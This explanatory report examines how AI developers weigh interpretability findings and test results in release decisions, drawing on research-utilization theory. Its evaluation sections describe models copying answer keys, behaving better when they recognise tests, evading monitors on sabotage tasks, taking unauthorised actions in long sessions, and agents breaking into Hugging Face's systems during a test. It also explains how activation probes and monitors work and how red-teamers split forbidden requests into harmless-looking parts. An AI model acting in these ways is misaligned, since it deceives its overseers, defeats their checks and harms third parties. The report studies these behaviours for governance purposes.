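# How AI developers use interpretability and test results in release decisions that cannot wait for proof

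## Release decisions, the evidence behind them and where the time pressure comes from

A release decision is an AI developer's choice about who may use a new model, on what terms and from what date. The models in this report are large language models, programs that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind train on huge amounts of text and then train further to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. A model that can find and repair security flaws can also help criminals find them. Tests cannot cover everything that millions of users will ask of a model, and no one can yet prove from its inner workings how it will behave. Developers therefore base their decisions on test results, research on the model's internals and judgement, often within weeks.

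### The options between full release and none

A developer's staff usually work with a model before outsiders do. This internal deployment has its own risks, since the model may have access to the company's code and computers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out three stages: research in sealed-off test environments, practical work by employees, and use by outside people and organisations. A model needs a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next.

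A developer can release a model to selected partners only. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the document it published about the model's tests, risks and safeguards, says the partners were organisations that maintain important software and could use the model only for cybersecurity work. Anthropic chose to impose the restriction, which a footnote says its safety policy did not require.

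With staged access, a developer gives more people access to a model over time. Google expands its models in phases by language and region, according to its *Progress Report* (2026), and may let a few trusted testers use a model before the full assessment of its dangerous capabilities. A developer can also release a model broadly and add safeguards to limit harm, such as trained refusals, automatic filters and monitoring, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists several added safeguards, including a more cautious refusal setting for users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk.

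The remaining option before launch is to delay, as OpenAI did with the next model in that line, GPT-6.1 Astra. After launch, a developer can withdraw a model or an update, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it took back an update to GPT-4o within days. Withdrawal works only while the developer runs the model on its own servers. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it cannot recall them, and people who download them may be able to remove the safeguards.

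### Who decides

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, staff experts draft a periodic risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final decision on the risk assessment and any deployment plans that depend on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a say in who sits on the board, learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve it only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little to the danger that other companies' models already create.

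Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the decision, and can do so without waiting for the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board may reverse it. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but in November the company still described the group and the committee as having these roles.

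Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. If a model has reached one, "the appropriate governance function" must also accept the remaining risk before outsiders get access to the model. The framework does not identify that function. A Responsibility and Safety Council evaluates research, projects and collaborations. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page lists Lila Ibrahim and Helen King as its co-chairs.

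At all three companies, the people who accept the risk therefore work for the business that a delay would hurt. Their judgement may still be right, but they have reasons to want the launch when they weigh the evidence.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Developers need different tests for a model's capability, which is what it can do when somebody tries hard to get it to, and its propensity, which is what it tends to do in ordinary use. OpenAI measures capability using a version of the model that almost never refuses and gives it the best available tools, because a determined attacker would look for the same advantages. Testers measuring propensity want the version that users will get, in conditions as close to real work as they can manage.

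Whether capability or propensity matters more depends on the danger. When a person misuses a model, the person supplies the intention, so developers need to know whether the model can help and whether the safeguards hold. When the danger is that a model acts against its developer's wishes, its propensity to do so matters too, and Google includes propensity when assessing that class of risk. Capability and propensity can also move in opposite directions. Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far by nearly every measure (alignment is the degree to which a model behaves as its developer intends). But it rated the risk from misalignment higher than for earlier models, though still very low, because bad actions were rare but a more capable model can do more damage with each one.

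### The kinds of evidence

Most of the evidence comes from behavioural evaluations, which judge a model by its outputs and actions. A tester might give a model a hundred programming tasks, leave the answer key where the model can read it and count how often the model copies it. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own staff's coding tasks and found about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers can easily repeat such tests and compare the results from one model to the next.

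Test results are harder to interpret when the question is whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties, treats a low score on some tests as grounds for ruling a threshold out, but does not treat a high score as proof that the model has crossed it. OpenAI also treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on capability, since users may later find better ways to draw an ability out. These positions are in tension because a low score might reflect a weak attempt to draw out the ability. OpenAI therefore applies a safety margin. When it could not rule a threshold out, it has sometimes treated the model as having crossed it, even without direct evidence.

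Red-teaming is less structured than standard testing. People or automated systems attack the model, looking for failures that standard tests don't anticipate, for instance by splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts. One of Google's teams completed more than 350 such exercises in 2025. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but how much developers can learn from a failed one depends on the skill and time that went into it.

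An uplift trial tests how much a model helps people do a task. Researchers might ask two groups of biology graduates to write a laboratory protocol, give one group the model and the other only the internet, and have experts mark the results. Such trials come closest to measuring what matters under the policies. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons concerns how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, and a test of the model alone cannot measure that difference. Anthropic ran an uplift trial on virology protocols for Claude Mythos Preview. These trials take time because someone has to recruit the participants, wait for them to finish and grade their work.

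Monitoring real use means checking what a model does for actual users, with automatic detectors and people who review what the detectors flag. It removes the doubt about whether a test resembles reality. But it requires somebody to be using the model already, so before a public release developers can monitor only internal deployment and trials with partners.

Interpretability, also called white-box analysis, is the study of a model's internal computations. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer to produce the next word. Recurring patterns in these numbers are called learned features. Researchers commonly find them by training a second network to rebuild the activations from a large dictionary of patterns, using only a few patterns at a time. They then read the passages in which a pattern is strongest and label it.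 If those passages all concern forged documents, they might label it "forgery". The label is an interpretation, and the pattern may also respond to other things.

A probe works the other way round, from a label to a pattern. Researchers collect activations from, say, a thousand honest answers and a thousand lies, and fit a formula that separates them:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, w a list of weights learned from the examples and b a constant. A high score on a new answer suggests a lie, at least if the answer resembles the examples. Developers can run detectors of this kind continuously. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes classifiers that read a model's internal activity at every token (word or word fragment) it produces and pass suspicious cases to more expensive automated investigators. The monitoring system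 adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

A probe can show that a pattern in a model's activations accompanies a behaviour without showing that the pattern causes it. Steering gives stronger evidence of causation. Researchers replace an internal activation h with h + αv, where v is the pattern and α sets how strongly they add it (or, if negative, suppress it), and watch how the behaviour changes. If the model misbehaves more when they suppress a representation of "this is a test", its good behaviour probably depended partly on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be under test. Anthropic ran experiments of this type on Claude Mythos Preview. However, strong steering can put the model into a state that it would never reach in use, and its behaviour may then change only because the steering has disrupted its normal functioning. Steering also does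 not show how often a behaviour will occur after release.

### Why a research result may not carry over

A sound finding may not apply to the model being released. Researchers outside the large companies often work on smaller models, which they can open up and retrain, and a method that works on those may fail on a larger one. Inside the companies, the mismatch is usually between snapshots, versions of a model saved at different points in its training. Unless otherwise noted, the results in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview come from the final snapshot, but some of the troubling behaviour it describes came from earlier ones. Later training may have removed that behaviour or only made it rarer.

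An artificial test setting can also distort the results. Testers cannot let a model attack a real bank, so they build a simulated one, and a model that recognises the simulation may behave better than it would elsewhere. In its policy, Anthropic declines to guarantee that it can keep making a strong case against sabotage, partly because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

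Researchers also plant defects by training a model to hide a goal or instructing it to cheat, then see whether their methods catch it. They need a known defect to count how often the methods miss. But a planted defect may be cruder than one that arises in ordinary training, and so easier to find. Tests that instruct a model to misbehave may also overstate the risk. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade its monitors on sabotage tasks, but this result rests largely on tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade them. It is good evidence that the model can evade the monitors, but weak evidence that it would try to without being told.

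Short tests can miss unauthorised actions that are likely in long sessions. If a model takes such an action on average once in every 1,000 steps, independently of what came before, a 20-step test has about a 2% chance of containing one, and a 2,000-step working session has about an 86% chance. Real errors are not independent, and a model that has gone wrong once may make things worse, so developers cannot simply scale up the results of short tests to estimate the risk in long sessions.

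A test can use the right model and a realistic task and still leave out the people who use the model's output. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, give the example of a rail operator that uses AI to rank job applicants. Recruiters may be swayed just by seeing some applications listed first, and a score for the model alone would not show this effect. They write for organisations that adopt AI and can study its use in their own offices. A developer with customers in thousands of workplaces is less able to study how people use the model in each one.

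### Where the time pressure comes from

Better evidence would narrow most of these gaps, but nearly all of it takes time to gather. Competition is the most familiar reason developers are short of time. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its promise to delay a highly capable model for safety applies mainly when it has a clear lead. Competitors' releases can also change the safety standard a model must meet. OpenAI may lower its required safeguards after a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, if it announces the change, stays more protective than the competitor and does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Google also considers what other public models can already do.

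Meanwhile, each round of further training produces a new snapshot of the model, and the results for the old one start to become outdated. Google checks snapshots for material gains in capability and repeats its full assessment only if the gains could undermine the earlier case for safety. This is practical, but it means that some versions are released on evidence from earlier ones.

Studies lag behind the pace of releases. OpenAI now releases models more often, so its framework relies on automated tests for routine launches. It uses slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies, to check that the automated tests still measure the right thing. Outside review is also slow. Anthropic's policy gives external reviewers 30 days to comment on a risk report.

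Internal use adds a deadline that the public does not see. Staff want a stronger model as soon as it exists, and each day of use exposes the company to whatever is wrong with it. Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour review and six weeks before publishing its system card. When Anthropic finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public, it allows itself 30 days to publish an analysis.

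An incident can force a decision on any day. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents, models working through tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. The next warning came from tests. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, reports that the company had concluded the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of evaluations, that it could not rule out the highest level of cyber capability in Astra. Firmer evidence took until September 1, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it believed the model had reached that level. OpenAI released the model two days later.

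### What the law requires developers to write down

Developers document part of this reasoning under two sets of rules. One is the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The other is California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, a binding state law. Both call for a written framework that explains how the developer assesses and limits the gravest risks, and for a report on each new covered model. Under the Code, the developer prepares a Safety and Security Model Report before putting the model on the market. Under SB 53, it publishes a transparency report by the time it deploys the model. Both also set deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

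OpenAI says it records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. The harms it considers include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage, a much lower threshold than the thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage in its own Preparedness Framework. The company also says it reviews the legal framework at least once a year and publishes material changes within 30 days.

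For models covered by the EU rules, OpenAI updates the report when it has reasonable grounds to think that something, such as further training or a serious incident, has materially undermined the case for accepting the risks. For its most capable models, it also checks every six months whether an update is due. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code, or if a more capable model is less than a month away. A company that launches models often may be able to use the last exception at many of its checks.

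## What policy studies found about how research enters decisions

Developers' published documents list the tests that preceded a release, but a listed test may not have affected the decision. Staff may have run it after executives had decided, or included it because company policy required it. Policy scholars met the same problem in the 1970s, when the US government funded a great deal of social research and observers complained that officials ignored it. The sociologist Carol Weiss asked officials what they did with research. She concluded that they used it more than the complaints suggested, but seldom by reading a study and following its recommendations.

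### Seven meanings of research use

In 1979 Weiss distinguished seven things people mean when they talk about using research. The table follows AcaWiki's summary of her article, *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*. The examples from AI evaluation are illustrations, not accounts of particular decisions.

| Meaning | How research enters | Example from AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-driven | A discovery leads to applied research, then to development and use | Researchers find a pattern of activations that accompanies lying, and engineers build a monitor around it |
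| Problem-solving | People who agree on a goal look for research, or commission it, to find the means | A developer wants to know whether a model helps novices make a pathogen and pays for an uplift trial |
| Interactive | Researchers are one group among many who pool what they know | Testers, security engineers, product staff and trial customers compare partial findings before a launch |
| Political | People who have already taken a side use research as ammunition | Staff who already want a delay circulate the worst red-teaming result |
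| Tactical | The existence of the research helps, whatever it finds | A company answers its critics by pointing to an outside study that has only just begun |
| Enlightenment | Ideas from many studies gradually change how people think | Staff who have read about evaluation awareness stop taking a perfect safety score at face value |
| Intellectual enterprise | Research and policy influence each other, and both follow the interests of the period | Public interest in AI agents draws money to agent tests, and the results feed that interest |

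Weiss thought that social science rarely enters policy by the knowledge-driven route, because its findings are seldom authoritative enough to compel a policy and are not easily turned into technologies. AI research differs on the second point, since engineers can turn a probe into a working monitor.

Most people have the problem-solving route in mind when they ask whether research "made a difference". Weiss considered this expectation wildly optimistic because the route requires so many conditions. Someone must have the authority to make a well-defined decision that depends on information, and the people involved must know which information they need. The research must fit the circumstances of the choice, give a clear, well-supported answer, and arrive on time in a form the decision-makers understand. It also must not conflict with strong political interests. Weiss observed that when all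 these conditions are met, the decision is usually a narrow one made at a low level.

A release decision meets the earlier conditions more easily, because the question is fairly definite, somebody has the authority to answer it, and the developer's own policy often specifies what information is needed. The later conditions are harder to meet, because results are ambiguous, they may come after the launch date, and a finding that supports delay runs against the company's commercial interest. Weiss's remark about narrow decisions also seems to apply. A measured false-alarm rate may well be enough to decide how sensitive to make an automatic filter, but it will not be enough to decide whether to release the model.

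Weiss believed that social research influences policy mostly through enlightenment, but she did not think this guaranteed good results. False generalisations can spread as easily as true ones, and sensational findings get more attention than careful ones. Social research also tends to complicate a question, so advocates of nearly any policy can find something in it to support them. A striking anecdote about a misbehaving model could spread in the same way, without the detail that testers had instructed the model to misbehave.

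### Instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use

Many scholars divide research use into only three kinds, which Landry, Amara and Lamari (2001) define in *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*. In instrumental use, a study leads people to a decision they would not otherwise have made. In conceptual use, a study gives them new ideas or a new interpretation of the facts without changing the decision. In symbolic use, they cite research to legitimise views they already hold.

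Suppose a test finds that a model copies the answer key in 4% of programming tasks. If the developer delays the launch for two weeks to train the behavior away, its use of the result is instrumental. If the model launches on schedule but staff begin to suspect that other programming scores are inflated, the use is conceptual. If executives had already decided to launch and cite the 4% to show how thoroughly the company tests its models, the use is symbolic. The system card could contain the same sentence in all three cases.

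The definition of instrumental use is a particular problem for safety tests. Most pre-launch tests come out well enough for the launch to proceed, so they change nothing, and a strict reading would not count them as instrumental. But a test still governed the decision if a bad result would have stopped the launch. It makes more sense to ask what the developer would have done with a different result, though outsiders can rarely answer that unless the developer committed to a response in advance.

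Conceptual use is hard to observe for another reason, which is that it leaves no event to point to. Conaway, formerly chief research officer of the Massachusetts education department, thinks it is probably far more common than instrumental use but much harder to measure. Landry and colleagues pass on the criticism that conceptual and symbolic use are catch-all categories. They prefer a ladder with six rungs, on which each stage builds on the one below:

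1. Transmission: the researcher sends the results to the people concerned.
2. Cognition: those people read and understand them.
3. Reference: they cite the work in their own reports and plans.
4. Effort: they try to adopt the results.
5. Influence: the results affect their choices.
6. Application: the results lead to applications and further work.

A citation in a system card reaches the third rung of the ladder, two short of influence. In a survey of 1,129 Canadian social scientists, Landry and colleagues found the main barriers at the bottom, where researchers first send their work to someone who might use it. A researcher inside an AI company can do this in person, while an academic may not know whom to contact. For this report's purposes, the survey is limited because it asked researchers whether their work had influenced others, which they may not have known.

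Weiss's interviews give a mixed picture of how honest symbolic use is. One official reported reading research to clarify a position before taking it, then looking for every article that would support it. About 15% of the officials mentioned looking for research to back up an argument, often before a budget hearing. In *Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion* (1980), Weiss suggests that when people have to argue in the language of research, its rules may change their positions. Developers who have to defend a release with published test results could face similar pressure, since some arguments look weak once they are written down beside the results.

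### Knowledge creep and decisions without a decider

For the 1980 article, Weiss and her colleagues interviewed 155 senior people in federal, state and local mental health agencies and asked whether they consciously used social science research in making decisions at work. Eleven per cent said never. Another 22% said they did not use it consciously but thought they absorbed it. Ten per cent said they used it but could not describe how, and 50% described general uses such as keeping up with the field. Only 7% could describe a specific use. For example, a federal official said the agency had shifted its emphasis from inpatient to outpatient care because of data on treating alcoholics.

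Weiss called the typical process "knowledge creep". People read a study, interpret it in light of what they already know and combine it with what they have heard elsewhere. When they later act on this combined knowledge, they cannot say which part came from which source. When interviewers asked respondents to name a useful study, 72% did, but most of them had great difficulty, and a few took a title off the bookshelf.

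Many of the officials also denied that they made decisions. In trial interviews, asking about their decisions caused so much discomfort that Weiss's team asked about the main functions of their jobs instead. Officials in Washington said that Congress and local clinics made the decisions, while people at the clinics said they did what the rules allowed. People at the top thought they were approving bargains already struck lower down, and people lower down thought their proposals disappeared into the system.

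Part of this was modesty about their own influence, but Weiss argued that policy often does form without anyone choosing it, a process she called decision accretion. In one of her examples, a local programme rings a federal agency to ask what to do when it has more applicants than places. A staff member improvises an answer. Over the next few weeks three other cities ring with similar questions, the staff repeat the advice, and it becomes policy. In other cases a policy is the side effect of a choice about something else. A state agency that is short of space moves to a suburb with poor public transport and so employs fewer inner-city residents, while another of its offices is trying to recruit more minority staff.

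The same thing could happen at an AI developer. A team has a week to test a model, so it picks 200 simulated tasks that it can run in that time. The next team uses the same tasks so that it can compare results, and after a year they have become the company's working definition of safe behaviour. Meanwhile, engineers get early access to a new model and start relying on it, and the sales staff promise it to a customer for June. Each of these steps has made the release harder to delay, even though nobody has decided to release the model.

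Weiss's account fits the months before a release better than the release itself. At large developers, a named person approves the launch at a definite point, while many of the officials Weiss interviewed could not identify such a point in their own work. Those officials were also more likely to seek out research when they entered a new field, faced a choice with serious or expensive consequences, or expected somebody to challenge them, and the release of a powerful new model meets all three conditions. By the launch meeting, however, earlier choices have determined which tests exist and how long they ran. A researcher who wants to influence the outcome may therefore achieve more by helping to design the tests than by sending a memo in the final week.

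### Truth tests and utility tests

Weiss and Michael Bucuvalas used the same interviews to study which research studies officials found useful, and published the results in 1980 as "Truth Tests and Utility Tests". *Evaluation's Impact*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare class notes from a later talk by Weiss, describes the method. Her team took 50 studies funded by the National Institute of Mental Health and summarized each one's question, methods, findings and implications in two pages. They matched the summaries to each official's work, so someone responsible for alcoholism services read about alcoholism. The officials then rated the studies on characteristics including the quality of the methods, the fit with current agency policy and the political mood, and whether the findings gave clear directions for action. They also said how likely they would be to rely on the findings if the issue came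 up.

Weiss and Bucuvalas concluded that officials apply two tests to research. The truth test is whether they can trust a study, either because its methods are sound or because its results agree with what they already know and expect. The utility test is whether the study gives them direction, either by recommending practical steps or by challenging how people currently think about the problem.

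Weiss found that officials rated studies that challenged their agency's policy as more useful, though she had expected them to prefer research that agreed with their beliefs and to care only a little about its quality. A study that showed what everybody already believed was not news to them. But officials who read a study that undermined accepted ideas wanted time to think and to talk it over with others before acting on it.

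These findings are about intentions, because the officials said in interviews what they would do if an issue arose. The study they were discussing posed no immediate threat to anyone's budget, so it was easy to welcome a challenge.

Both tests would apply to an interpretability result used in a release decision. Suppose a model takes unauthorised actions in 1% of simulated work sessions, and the rate rises to 6% when researchers suppress its internal representation of "this is a test". To judge the quality of this finding, decision-makers would want to know the rate when researchers suppress an unrelated pattern just as strongly. If it rises to 5%, most of the original increase probably comes from disrupting the model rather than from reducing its awareness of being tested. They would also want the experiment repeated on the version that the company intends to release. The finding's fit with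 staff expectations would matter too, since staff who have often seen the model write that a task looks artificial will accept the finding more readily than those who never have.

The finding is more useful as a challenge to current thinking than as a guide to action. It casts doubt on every other good score from the same simulations. But like other steering results, it doesn't show how often the behavior would occur in real use, and it leaves open whether the remedy is more realistic tests, closer monitoring or more training. The officials Weiss studied wanted time to absorb findings that challenged their thinking. A developer two weeks from launch has little time, and may believe the result, think it important and still release the model on schedule.

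Suppose the researchers search the model for signs of hidden deception and find none. Most people at the company expected this, so they have less reason to examine the method, and the result clearly implies that the release can go ahead. It would easily pass both tests even if the method misses half of all deceptive models. The tests describe how people judge research. To judge it well, a developer has to check welcome results at least as hard as unwelcome ones, and decide how hard based on the harm each kind of mistake would do.

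### Research beside ordinary knowledge

In *Usable Knowledge* (1979), the political scientist Charles Lindblom and the education policy scholar David Cohen argue that professional research is only one of several ways to solve a social problem. They argue that researchers can only make a partial contribution, and that those who seek to be authoritative misunderstand their own trade.

*Current Empirical Research on Evaluation Utilization* (Cousins and Leithwood, 1986) summarises a contrast between research and ordinary knowledge, which makes up most of the knowledge behind a decision. Ordinary knowledge comes from practical experience, and people in an organisation usually share it. It takes account of local conditions and covers the whole situation. Research tends to leave out local conditions and examine a few things closely, so at best it supplements what people already know. The paper also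 reviews 65 studies of how people in education, mental health and social services used evaluations. It sorts the influences on use into twelve factors, six concerning the evaluation itself and six concerning the setting in which people made the decision.

In an AI company, ordinary knowledge includes an engineer's sense that a model has become careless on long tasks, a support team's memory of what users complained about last time, and an executive's view of which colleagues tend to exaggerate. People can use some of this knowledge to spot problems that no standard test covers. But it comes from earlier models, so it can become outdated more easily than the knowledge of Lindblom and Cohen's city officials and school principals. Someone who spent a year learning one model's habits may be wrong about its successor after a single round of training.

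Experience can also mislead people about things that have not changed. Weiss later studied DARE, a programme in which uniformed police officers spent an hour a week in American schools teaching children to refuse drugs. Between 60% and 80% of school districts ran it. Random-assignment evaluations found that children who took part were no less likely to use drugs as teenagers, but the districts kept running it. Weiss's team interviewed the people responsible for the programme in four districts in each of four states with a statewide evaluation. Some districts had many anecdotes suggesting that the programme worked locally. Others had never expected a weekly lesson to change what teenagers did five years later, and valued the programme because children and police officers got to know each other.

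About eight years after the first negative evidence appeared, many districts were cutting back or dropping DARE. MIT OpenCourseWare gives two explanations, that the findings had slowly changed how people thought and that teenage drug use no longer felt like a crisis. Weiss acknowledged that the case was a corrective to her earlier finding about challenges to the status quo. The case also shows that people who seem to ignore a test result may care about something the test did not measure. A developer's staff might keep a model that scores badly on honesty because customers find it pleasant to work with, and better evidence about honesty would not end a disagreement over keeping the model.

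### Researchers and decision-makers as separate communities

Another explanation for the neglect of research is that researchers and officials belong to separate communities. Nathan Caplan called this the two-communities theory in 1979. *Do Policy Makers Use Academic Research?*, a later re-examination of the theory, quotes his description of policymakers as practical people "concerned with obvious and immediate issues", while social scientists are interested in pure science. On this view, researchers and officials want different things from a study and have trouble understanding each other, so they need go-betweens or closer contact.

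*Social scientists and decision makers look at the usefulness of mental health research* (Weiss and Weiss, 1981) compared the 155 officials from the mental health interviews with 100 social scientists. The social scientists expected officials to judge research by different standards from their own, but the two groups judged it in much the same ways. If this holds more generally, a report may go unused because of deadlines, budgets or the structure of the organisation, even when its readers understand it well.

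In AI, the widest gap between communities is between a developer and outside academics. Inside the company, the tester and the executive may have similar training, see each other often, and both own shares. This makes them unlikely to misunderstand each other as badly as Caplan feared, but it may also make them agree too easily.

Cash and colleagues, in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), offer a way to describe both problems. They studied how science and technology can contribute to development that protects the environment, and argued that such efforts work better when people manage the boundary between knowledge and action in ways that increase salience, credibility and legitimacy together. Salience is relevance to the decision, including its timing. Credibility is the scientific adequacy of the evidence. Legitimacy is the perception that the people who produced the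 knowledge were fair, unbiased and respectful of those it affects.

Efforts to improve one quality can harm another. A developer's own test of its latest snapshot is highly salient and may be technically excellent, but outsiders have reason to doubt that the developer would publicise a bad result. A university's study of last year's model has more legitimacy but is less informative about the model about to be released. The developer could make the university's work more salient by inviting it to test the new snapshot, but the work would lose much of its legitimacy if the developer also chose the questions and approved the text before publication. Weiss and Bucuvalas's truth and utility tests roughly cover credibility and salience. They leave out legitimacy because Weiss and Bucuvalas asked what officials thought of a study, not what the public would think of the officials' use of it.

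### Whether the theories fit AI laboratories

These theories come from a different setting than AI development. A literature review by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, notes that many early studies of research use looked at federal officials, mostly in social policy. AI developers are private companies that test computer programs.

There is still a good case for applying the theories to AI developers, because they are organisations in which some people run the tests, others summarise them and someone else decides, and departments want different things. Information gets lost or simplified along the way, as it does in a ministry. Davies and Nutley (2008), in *Learning More About How Research-Based Knowledge Gets Used*, describe a social process in which people interpret findings together and combine them with experience and local constraints. They reject the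 view that an individual starts with a question, looks up the research, weighs it and applies the answer. They also argue that calling something "evidence" is a political act, because it gives that knowledge more weight than other knowledge. A company makes such a choice whenever it reports a benchmark score in a table and leaves an experienced tester's unease out of the document.

One difference is that AI developers can get more direct evidence than Weiss's mental health officials had. The officials had to decide whether a study of some clinics applied to theirs, whereas a developer can test the model it plans to release and repeat the test the next day. The developer can also write down beforehand what it will do if the score passes a certain level. Instrumental use ought therefore to be more common among developers than it was among the officials. The 7% in Weiss's study is the share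 of officials who could give a concrete example of using research, and does not measure how many decisions depended on it.

DARE's critics waited eight years to see a change, while an AI developer may release several generations of models in far less time. If enlightenment always took that long, it would come too late to help with most release decisions. But the same small group of people may handle one launch after another, so a new idea could spread through a company within months. The older studies give little basis for estimating how quickly that would happen.

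The most serious difference is that an AI developer often designs the test, carries it out, interprets the result, decides on the release and collects the revenue. Weiss showed officials studies that other people had written, and the officials earned nothing if the results were favourable, though some did use research to defend their budgets. The main concern in the older literature is that decision-makers neglect research. A developer may use research heavily, and so look exemplary by the standards of the 1970s, but still go wrong by running tests that its model is likely to pass, or by ending the search for problems once it has enough good news.

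Outsiders trying to learn what really happened in a release decision are also in a worse position than Weiss was. She identified her respondents by number rather than name, and some told her frankly that research was worthless or that they used it to win arguments. Developers, by contrast, write system cards for customers, regulators and the press. In her later talk, Weiss said that politicians often listen to lobbyists more readily than to researchers because they know the lobbyists' biases and because a lobbyist who misinforms them will lose credibility. Readers of a system card know the developer's bias just as well, but they are less able to catch an error because they usually cannot repeat the test on the same snapshot with the same access.

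For these reasons, the theories are more reliable as a source of questions than of predictions. They help people ask whether the evidence for a release changed the decision, changed how people saw the problem, or was used to justify a decision already made. What officials did half a century ago is not enough to show which of these happened.

Two papers from 2026 approach the gap between AI evidence and decisions from other traditions. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, start from financial audit and from assurance cases, the structured arguments that engineers use to justify safety-critical systems. They propose that an organisation should take an action D only if

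Conf(D | E) > τ(D)

where E is the available evidence, Conf is the confidence that the evidence justifies the action, on a scale from 0 to 1, and τ is a threshold that the organisation sets in advance according to the stakes. In their example, two hospitals use the same diagnostic model and both measure 94% accuracy. One introduced it through a randomised rollout and records every case in which a doctor overrules it, while the other let doctors use it as they liked. The first hospital has much better grounds for keeping the model, although the accuracy figures are identical. Srivastava and Sah leave open how to calculate the confidence, so the formula imposes discipline on an argument without settling it. It does require the organisation to fix its threshold before seeing the results, which would make symbolic use harder.

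Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, compare most AI testing to a clinical trial and argue that organisations also need something like epidemiology, which follows what happens once many different people use a treatment. Their forum, FRAME, plans to observe large panels of people using commercial AI systems and turn the observations into indicators that managers can use. In Cash and colleagues' terms, this is an attempt to make evaluation more salient. Like Holmes and colleagues, Schwartz and Waters write mainly for organisations that adopt AI. A developer, by contrast, has to approve a new model before this kind of evidence exists.

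## How much evidence a release decision needs

A developer that cannot wait for complete evidence must decide how much is enough. Srivastava and Sah's formula requires an organisation to set a confidence threshold according to the stakes, but doesn't show how high it should be. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists can set such thresholds without making value judgments. Decision theory offers a simple way to calculate one.

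### The argument from inductive risk

Inductive risk is the risk of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis on evidence that falls short of proof. The philosopher Carl Hempel coined the term in 1965, but the best-known argument about it is older. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Scientists, in their work as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
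2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. To accept one, a scientist must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it must be depends on how serious, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. Scientists therefore make value judgments as part of their scientific work.

Rudner compared the claim that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. People would demand much stronger evidence about the drug, because a mistake could kill someone. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that their first bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in those terms.

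The logic of the argument has held up well. In *The validity of the argument from inductive risk*, Brown and Stegenga (2024) found a small flaw in what they consider its best reconstruction and fixed it with a minor amendment. Much of the dispute is about the first premise.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people act on that probability. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain active virus. A doctor who wants to inoculate children needs to be surer that the batch is safe than a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys. A scientist who accepts the batch as safe may be using a standard that is high enough for the monkeys but too low for the children. If everyone used the stricter standard, the vet would reject vaccine that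 was good enough for the monkeys. If the scientist instead reports the probability that the batch is safe, the doctor and the vet can each decide whether it is high enough.

It is attractive for an AI company to have testers estimate a risk and executives decide whether to accept it. A test team could report a 2% chance that a model has a dangerous flaw, and executives could accept that risk for a release to 40 vetted partners but not for a release to the public.

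Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 2% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 2%, and so has still made a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that ordinary scientific practice looks nothing like his description, since textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability.

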